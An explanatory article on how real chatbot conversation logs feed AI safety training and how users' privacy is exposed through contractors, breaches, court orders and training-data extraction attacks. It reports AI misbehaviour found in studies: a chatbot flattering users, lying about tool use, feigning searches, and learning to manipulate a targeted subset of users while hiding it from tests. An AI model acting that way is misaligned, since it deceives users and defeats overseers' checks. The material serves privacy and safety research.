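# Using real user conversations for AI safety training while protecting privacy

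## How conversation logs enter safety training and how they can be exposed

Companies that run AI chatbots keep conversation logs, which are records of what people write and what the models answer, along with any attached account data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has billions of them, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Companies use some logs for safety training, which aims to reduce harmful or unwanted behaviour in a model and includes training separate classifiers to detect such behaviour. Logs are useful for this because they show how people actually use and misuse a chatbot, and where it fails them. They also contain diagnoses, confessions, and the names of relatives and colleagues who never opened an account.

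Companies therefore need to preserve the alignment value of the data as well as protect privacy, because deleting every log immediately would protect users but leave nothing to learn from. Alignment value is how much a dataset helps to find, measure or correct unwanted model behaviour.

An invented example helps show how a conversation log reaches a model. Ruth Amsel works nights at the only glassworks in Marrowby, a small town. She has Behçet's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, and has hidden it from her foreman. At two in the morning she gives a chatbot a draft email calling in sick, signed with her full name, and asks for a more convincing excuse. A few messages later she writes that she has not slept properly for weeks and that the shift would run better without her, and then that everyone would be better off without her. The chatbot polishes the email, praises her for thinking of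 her colleagues, and does not ask whether she is safe.

Ruth's name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies a person by itself, like an email address or an account number. The glassworks, the town and the illness are indirect identifiers, which each fit many people but together probably fit only one. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) make the same distinction in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, classing passport numbers as direct identifiers and dates and places of birth as indirect ones.

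### From stored log to training example

If Ruth uses a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on her conversation unless she has opted out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists better safety among the benefits of this training. According to the same document, even if Ruth has opted out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation if she then presses the thumbs-down button under the reply that failed her.

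Before training, the company de-identifies the log by removing account links and identifiers, which makes people less likely to be recognized but doesn't rule it out. In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said personal details may remain after this step. The de-identified copy can also be kept after the original is deleted. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI promises to erase it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

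What happens next depends on which kind of training the company has in mind. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reviewer or another model writes the answer that Ruth should have received. It leaves the email alone, asks her directly whether she is thinking of suicide, and tells her where she can get help tonight. The company then adjusts the model so that this answer becomes more probable after a conversation like hers. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which presents a toolkit for such training, mentions another name for the step, behaviour cloning, since the aim is for the model to mimic the given response. Furukawa and Oprea write the quantity that training minimises as

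L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where r is the desired response, i the user's instruction, c the earlier conversation and θ the model's parameters. The formula scores only the response. Ruth's own messages count as given, so one might hope that the model would retain little of them. But a good answer to someone in distress usually repeats part of what the person has just said, and in that way the glassworks and the illness get into r.

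Preference training requires less work from the reviewer, who marks the better of two answers the model produces to Ruth's last message. The company uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a score s. In the usual formulation, the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. Comparing answers is useful for correcting faults such as flattery, which people recognise immediately but find hard to put into a rule.

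The conversation could instead become a labelled example for training a harm classifier. Someone tags it "possible suicide risk, indirect", and developers train the classifier on it alongside thousands of ordinary complaints about work. Ruth's messages are highly valuable for alignment because they contain none of the words that a keyword list would catch. The classifier outputs a score rather than text, so it cannot reproduce her email, but its scores may still reveal that the email was in the training set.

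The company can instead keep the conversation out of training and use it as a test prompt, sending it to each new version of the model to see whether the reply has improved. The model then can't reproduce Ruth's text, because it never trained on it. But the company keeps her text for as long as the test is useful, and engineers reread it whenever a version fails.

### Staff and contractors who read the logs

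Most of these uses begin with a person reading conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Leaked documents show contractors on the project, codenamed Project Lily internally, training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Sycophancy is a serious concern for OpenAI because plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that an earlier model, 4o, contributed to users' suicides by agreeing with them too much. Both aims belong to safety training as defined above, so Project Lily is good public evidence that a leading company uses real conversations for it.

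The contractors do not see usernames, but they do see more than the conversation. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a summary of the user's "memories" that reviewers can read with each prompt. It sometimes reveals earlier uses of the chatbot and the region where the user probably lives. OpenAI says that it first strips personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. Leaked prompts confirm that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

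Suppose the filter deletes Ruth's name and email address and leaves the rest. A contractor then reads about a rare illness, night shifts at a glassworks and a worried note to a foreman, perhaps under a summary that names her region. Most contractors wouldn't know who she is, but one who grew up near Marrowby might recognise her.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users do not know people read them. OpenAI did not say where it had told users until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. (Separately, European law requires companies to give people certain information when collecting their data.) OpenAI's current page about consumer data lists four reasons authorised staff and service providers may open user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve model performance. Opting out removes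 only the last. OpenAI says it logs all access and requires the staff concerned to take privacy training, and it advises users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, it does so for users who turn on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers first. Google notifies users of its chatbot Gemini that humans review some saved chats. Two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in the United States. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. The figure of millions in the title comes from the plaintiffs.

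### Breaches and court orders

Access rules don't protect logs from an intruder who copies the database. The intruder gets the logs as the company stored them, including those of users who opted out of training. If the company keeps a separate training set, that can be stolen too. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users whose accounts allowed training had ended up on image-hosting sites (Constantin, September 28).

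Courts can also lawfully order disclosure of the same stored conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output, which is stored in users' conversations, to show what it did with their work. In July 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI produce a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

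OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Wang had cited the sample's reduced size, OpenAI's de-identification of it, and a protective order already in force in the case. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill. The firm says it is unclear how thorough the de-identification was.

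On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, bringing the total across the two orders to 108 million. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the additional conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter that blocks the repetition of protected books and articles. This is presumably why the plaintiffs wanted them. The copyright question was still open in early November, when the publishers were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

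Deleting a chat or making it temporary kept it out of the 20 million chats, so Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, went slightly too far when he concluded that a court may one day see a person's chats "regardless of your privacy settings". Opting out of training is not listed among the exclusions.

In this case, protecting privacy also conflicts with preserving evidence. Deleting logs early is the surest way to protect someone like Ruth, but Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, in part for deleting ChatGPT logs. They also accuse the company of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the New York Daily News who speaks of "hiding and destroying evidence". A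 company that expects litigation has reason to keep logs it would otherwise delete, and staff, intruders and later courts can reach those logs for as long as it keeps them.

### Training text that comes back out of the model

Even after a company has deleted every copy of a log, a model trained on it may reveal some of its contents. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines memorisation as a model retaining information tied to specific training examples, rather than the general patterns the developer wanted it to learn. Suppose the model answer written for Ruth contained the words "working nights at the Marrowby glassworks with Behçet's must be exhausting". Given the opening "working nights at", a model that has learned only the general pattern will continue with a hospital or a warehouse. If it continues with the Marrowby glassworks, it has memorised the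 example.

Extraction means deliberately trying to get a model to reproduce its training text. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any such text instead of seeking a particular passage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Developers introduce this marker only in the later stages of training, so what the model generates after it tends to resemble the data from those stages. The team generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 supervised training examples are public, and found the closest training example to each sample.

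Memorisation looked negligible when measured by matching characters. Barbero and colleagues then compared the samples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and concluded that character matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten. In one pair, a generated arithmetic exercise and its training original score 0.70 by characters, below the customary threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 by meaning. The models reproduced training questions as well as answers, so a user's messages may not be safe even though the SFT formula does not score them.

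This needs some care to interpret as a finding about privacy. The two exercises differ mainly in the wrong options of a multiple-choice list. If those digits had been a phone number, the model would have generated a false one, which would have harmed no one. For Ruth, it is right to compare by meaning, because the story identifies her and a close paraphrase does the same damage as a quotation. The attack also requires control over the markers, which closed chatbots do not normally allow, so it does not directly apply to them.

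A targeted attacker starts with a person's name. Furukawa and Oprea built multi-turn medical and legal conversations from existing question-and-answer sets, added invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth, and fine-tuned models on the result. Because the details were invented, the models could not have learned them earlier from the web. Their attacker sees the probabilities the model gives each next word or word fragment, information that a company need not show to outsiders.

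Their method, COVA, works in two steps. It first collects many complete candidate answers, because a search that keeps only the most likely fragment at each point can discard the right answer before it is complete. It then corrects for what the model would predict for anyone. In an invented example, the model gives London a probability of 11% and Marrowby 2% after "The city of Ruth Amsel is", but 10% and 0.01% after "The city is". Adding Ruth's name raises London's probability only slightly but makes Marrowby two hundred times more likely. COVA uses this difference to rank the candidates.

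COVA recovered more than the standard search methods on every dataset, and even a little knowledge of the target's circumstances raised the success rate substantially. The study's best-informed attacker has the training record with the personal details removed, which is nearly what a contractor sees after filtering or an expert witness receives under a court order. The routes of exposure can therefore combine, because someone with a redacted log and access to the model's probabilities may be able to recover some of the removed details.

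Fine-tuning does not always increase the total leakage of personal details. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, before and after supervised training. On a synthetic dataset, every type of personal detail leaked more after training. On a small set of real pathology data, total leakage fell, but names leaked more and postcodes less, which is worse for patients. The paper's explanation is that the model had been guessing plausible postcodes before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning suppressed these guesses but made the model memorize particular names.

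Later training can also make memorised personal data easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, it was easier to extract email addresses that the models had already memorised from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails. This held for three models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. The models never produced the decoy addresses, which they had not seen before, so they were recalling addresses rather than inventing them. Reasoning ability and refusals changed little, so the usual pre-release checks would not have detected the leakage. The experiment covers only one corpus and one type of personal detail. If the result generalises, a company that tests for leakage only right after training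 on conversations may miss leakage that appears after later training.

A failed extraction proves little, because the tester may simply have searched badly. Canaries are a partial remedy, in use since 2019. A canary is an invented secret that the tester plants in the training data, for instance "the locker code is 739204", with the digits drawn at random. After training, the tester ranks all million possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. The usual measure, called exposure, is

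exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

which comes to about 20 if the planted code ranks first and to 1 if it lies halfway down the list. Nothing in ordinary language favours 739204 over any other code, so a high rank can only come from the training data. A low exposure is less conclusive. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites work in which the degree of word-for-word memorisation did not reliably predict whether a plain question would get the information out.

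Membership inference is a less ambitious attack, in which the attacker already has a text and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. Suppose Ruth's foreman has the email she eventually sent him. The model's average loss on it, which measures how badly the model predicts each word, is 2.1, while a comparable model that never trained on the email has a loss of 3.0. On other people's sick notes, both models have a loss of about 3.0. The gap suggests that Ruth's email was in the training set. If that set consisted of conversations tagged for suicide risk, the foreman can infer what she had kept from him, even though the model has not repeated any of the email. Few foremen would go to this trouble, but auditors run such tests because a model that withstands a strong one is also unlikely to reproduce whole passages of its training data. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) treats extractable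 memorisation and membership inference as the two most important notions when the concern is privacy rather than copyright.

### Which protection acts on which route

Five protections are common, and each leaves at least one way for private information to be exposed. Opt-outs and access limits govern who may use a log and who may open it. The other three change the text or the training. Redaction finds identifiers in the text and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. In rewriting, a model restates the whole text, and in privacy-aware rewriting it also replaces rare details with invented ones. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record, or one person, barely changes the probability of any output. Applied to training, it limits what the model can reveal but doesn't change the stored log.

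| Protection | Staff and contractors | Breach | Court order | Model repeats training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Ends reading for model improvement; abuse, support and legal grounds remain | No effect while the company stores the log | No effect while the company stores the log | Keeps new conversations out of training, unless the user sends feedback; earlier ones may already be in a model |
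| Access limits | Fewer readers, and a record of who read what | Fewer ways in; no help once an intruder has a copy | No effect on the order; a protective order can restrict who reads the logs | No effect |
| Redaction | Hides the identifiers it finds; the story remains | Protects the redacted copy, not the original | Protects users if the court accepts redacted copies | Fewer names to repeat; indirect identifiers often remain |
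| Rewriting | Protects against readers of the new version only | Protects the new version, not the original | The original stays within the court's reach while it exists | Removes most real details, except those that the rewriting model carries over |
| DP in training | No effect | No effect on stored logs | No effect on stored logs | Limits the influence of each record or person, to a degree that the developer chooses |

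## Deciding whether real conversations are needed

A company doesn't need to protect real conversations if it uses none, so before choosing among these protections, it has to work out what it would lose by writing its own test prompts and training examples. The answer differs for testing and training. OpenAI has published fairly good evidence that real logs help developers forecast how a model will behave with actual users. Experiments that train models on logs mostly report gains in helpfulness, but the few that measured safety found that training on users' approval can make it worse.

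### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a new model with prompts they have written, generated or picked for their difficulty. A bad answer to such a prompt shows that the failure is possible, but not how often users will run into it. OpenAI designed Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, to estimate that frequency. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, starts from ordinary conversations with the model already in use.

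Suppose that model is GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. Engineers draw user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message and discard the rest. If they draw Ruth's message that everyone would be better off without her, they keep the draft email and the remarks about sleep that came before it, and discard the reply that praised her for thinking of her colleagues. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply.

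Before release, GPT-5.4 answers conversations taken from GPT-5.2, and an automated audit searches its replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The engineers add whatever the audit finds to their list and write a fixed grading instruction for each item. A grader model applies these instructions to every reply, and the share it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the real rates with the forecast.

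The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how Ruth would have responded to a better one. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They removed identifiers automatically before the analysis and excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 behaviours they tracked range from hateful content and help with self-harm to lying about tool use.

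The most important question for a release decision is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, all about disallowed content. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so the comparison supports using a random sample of logs rather than a selection of the worst ones. The team did not test a well-made set of invented conversations, so the results do not show that a random sample of logs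 would beat one.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of exact rates, but some errors were much larger. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
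| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It forecast a small fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, but they became two and a half times as common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

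Across all 20 behaviours, Deployment Simulation did no better than the assumption that every rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast p by how surprising it makes the real count, K cases in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation did much worse on made-up facts and much better on lying about tools, which nearly cancel out, and its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the real rate for 8.

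This null result is stronger evidence against the regeneration step than against using real logs. A company can assume that rates will stay the same only if it already knows them, and OpenAI knew them because it had graded real conversations with GPT-5.2.

The team also looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4) must come from differences between the simulated system and the real one, such as tools that behave differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed a mismatch in how they sampled replies, but they have not yet published a ChatGPT forecast that shows the improvement.

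OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, and the team did file them before seeing the results. However, the team revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 was already in use, and corrected two errors in the baselines after seeing the results. Both corrections made the baselines harder to beat.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result misleads developers about how it behaves in real use. Williams and colleagues gave whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for the standard evaluations. Its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called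 solution.py.

Some of the standard evaluations were mathematics and programming benchmarks, which are easy to tell apart from chats, so evaluations that probe for scheming and for cheating on tasks are a more informative comparison. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in the tested model's reasoning in 26.8% of cases in the scheming evaluations and 1.2% in the cheating evaluations, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation. Careful writers could perhaps invent conversations that look equally ordinary, but these experiments don't include any.

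A random sample has little chance of containing very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe harms. The method also requires more stored data when the model acts as an agent. To simulate coding agents, the team used 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own employees and had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. Doing the same for customers would probably require keeping copies of their files as well as their conversations.

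### Searching logs for conversations that go badly

Deployment Simulation discards what the user wrote next, which often reveals a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a complementary method from early 2026. At OpenAI, reasoning models called AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, again only where users' settings allow it, and look for points where the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and quote the evidence. Models then group the verdicts into common themes.

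In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't say whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed so and wrote the macro without suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, somewhat annoyed, that all the data was gone. A grader who read only the macro might have approved it. In another case, the assistant promised for hours to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user's growing frustration revealed the problem.

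Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, but if, for example, 2 in 100 other conversations contained a violation, about 4 in 100 of the conversations with worsening mood would. A team looking for violations would then read about half as many conversations to find each one, though most would still contain no violation.

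As a check, the judges compared three models without being told what to look for. They found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, which matched earlier reports from users and OpenAI's release notes. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts on how serious a failure was. The test of this agreement contained a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic does, so a company cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect in daily use.

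A user's mood is an imperfect guide to whether the model answered badly. A user may be upset because the model rightly refused a request or gave an accurate but unwelcome answer. Missing a harmful answer because the user enjoyed it is a worse error. The judges would probably flag Ruth's conversation, since her messages grow darker, but they might well miss one in which the user grows more cheerful as the model praises a delusion. OpenAI used mood only to decide which conversations to examine and did not train models to improve users' moods.

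The search also creates new private records. A verdict on Ruth's conversation would quote her, so the glassworks and the illness could end up in a report about model failures. Sheahan removed direct quotations from her published examples and reworded the judges' verdicts where needed.

### Training on what users write next

Showing that real conversations improve testing doesn't show that they improve training. A conversation is useful for testing if it resembles what people will write to the next model, but a training example also needs a good answer. The log usually lacks one, since it records the old model's reply and sometimes the user's reaction.

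Training a model to imitate logged replies can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the logged replies came from older models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

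The team's own method learns from the user's next message instead. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model answers with a sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model this complaint and measures how it changes the probability of every word fragment in the original answer:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation before the answer, yᵢ is the i-th fragment of the answer, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the next message is a complaint that lowers the probability of "water" after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05. Then A is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, A stays close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it.

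After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains. None of the benchmarks measured safety, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to corrupt the model. If Ruth had thanked the chatbot for its kind words, training on that conversation would probably have taught it to repeat them.

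*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, reported larger gains from WildChat. One method has the model rewrite an answer to address the user's complaint, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The other summarises a person's past conversations in a profile and rewards answers that suit it. A judge model chose the untrained model's answers over the original ChatGPT answers 32.5% of the time. After training, this rose to 52.0% with rewrites and 51.3% with profiles.

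Rewrites helped much less without a separate reward model to filter out bad data. The improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, so the users' reactions alone were not enough to produce most of the gain.

Building profiles requires the company to link each person's conversations over time, which considerably weakens that person's privacy. Jin and colleagues also trained a model on the same prompts with a generic reward that ignored who was asking. It scored 77.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 77.9% for the model trained with profiles. Profiles made a larger difference to personalisation, where the score was 52.7% without them and 61.0% with them. A company that wants a generally better model, rather than one fitted to each user, therefore gains little from linking conversations.

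For reasoning, the same team found no public dataset of suitable real conversations, so it simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated feedback can evidently improve a model, at least in a field where mistakes are easy to locate. Jin and colleagues did not report a safety benchmark for either real or simulated conversations.

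Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more doubtful about the value of feedback. They asked a stronger model to improve answers that users had disliked, with and without the users' complaints. A reward model that was not shown the complaints scored the answers written without them higher 81% of the time. When it was shown the complaints, it scored the two kinds of answer about evenly. Training on the improved answers helped on short questions people had written for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones from real users. If a newer model can produce an equally good answer from the prompt alone, a company may not need to keep the rest of the conversation.

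### Approval as a lesson in flattery

User feedback can be misleading about safety because people sometimes dislike the right answer. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. They also read examples and found users praising models for complying with requests they should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, so most complaints had some other cause, but even a few misleading complaints can matter.

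Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, measured how much. They used a language model to sort users' reactions in WildChat into levels of satisfaction, and trained a reward model on about 186,000 of the results. It estimates the probability that satisfaction y exceeds each of the three lower levels, and scores a reply as

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

so that scores run from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. On established tests the model roughly matched others trained on paid annotators' preferences.

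Before training their reward model, Peng and colleagues looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. They then trained a second version without this correction. On prompts where refusing was right, the corrected version preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time and the uncorrected one 28.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance. The correction also lowered the preference for a helpful answer on harmless prompts, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Peng and colleagues used the reward model to train a chatbot and report gains in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing, but those gains don't show how safe the chatbot was.

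Meta has tested approval as a training target on live users. In its Meta AI chatbot, people can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Love Reactions rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. Since about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, the larger gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

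The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions, even though the training included a separate safety reward. Han and colleagues write that they increased Love Reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with these results. They had noticed that the new reward model penalised justified refusals and tried to filter out the examples that caused this, with little success.

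People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and the model also learned to say goodbye more often. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Sometimes the model said it turn after turn. Both versions ended replies with a question about half as often as before. This could be dangerous for someone like Ruth, because a good reply asks whether she is safe, and a warm farewell ends the conversation before she can answer.

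OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which now figures in the lawsuits over users' suicides. It finished releasing an update to the model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

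The buttons may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects. It is clearer that OpenAI's checks failed. Results on the written tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

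Real users took part in that trial, so a lack of real data does not explain the mistake. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win people's approval, then measured whether they approved of it. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see from early use and users' reports that something was wrong. The later Deployment Simulation study would have needed an extra grader to catch the same fault reliably, because its 20 behaviours include encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions but not flattery in general.

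Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown that this could go much further. They had one language model play users and rate the replies of a chatbot, Llama 3 8B. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll later worked on Deployment Simulation at OpenAI.

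The simulated users were designed to reward certain bad answers. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had already received safety training.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated the others properly. This would barely show in an average over all users, and public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Ordinary safety examples did not solve the problem even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they did improve the test scores. Having another model veto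 harmful conversations worked somewhat better. In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking at all.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers built the incentive to misbehave into them, so the results are weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot would learn such behaviour. They do show that a chatbot can learn to single out a small group of users, and that common remedies can hide the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues advise checking a model's answers on the kind of conversations it trained on, which gives companies that train on user feedback another reason to keep logs.

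### When real logs are worth seeking

For testing, real logs justify the privacy risk when developers need to know how often something happens in ordinary use, or suspect there are failures nobody has thought of. They also do when a failure depends on a long lead-up, as with Ruth, or shows only in the user's reaction, as with the macro. The answer should be able to change a decision, such as whether to release the model. Written adversarial tests are better for a known danger that is severe but very rare, because even a million conversations may not contain an example.

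The rarer a failure is, the more conversations a company needs to study it. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so a team should expect to grade about 270,000 replies to find ten cases. Made-up facts occurred in 322 of every 100,000, so finding ten cases takes only about 3,100 replies. A company that wants to study made-up facts has no good reason to collect hundreds of thousands of conversations.

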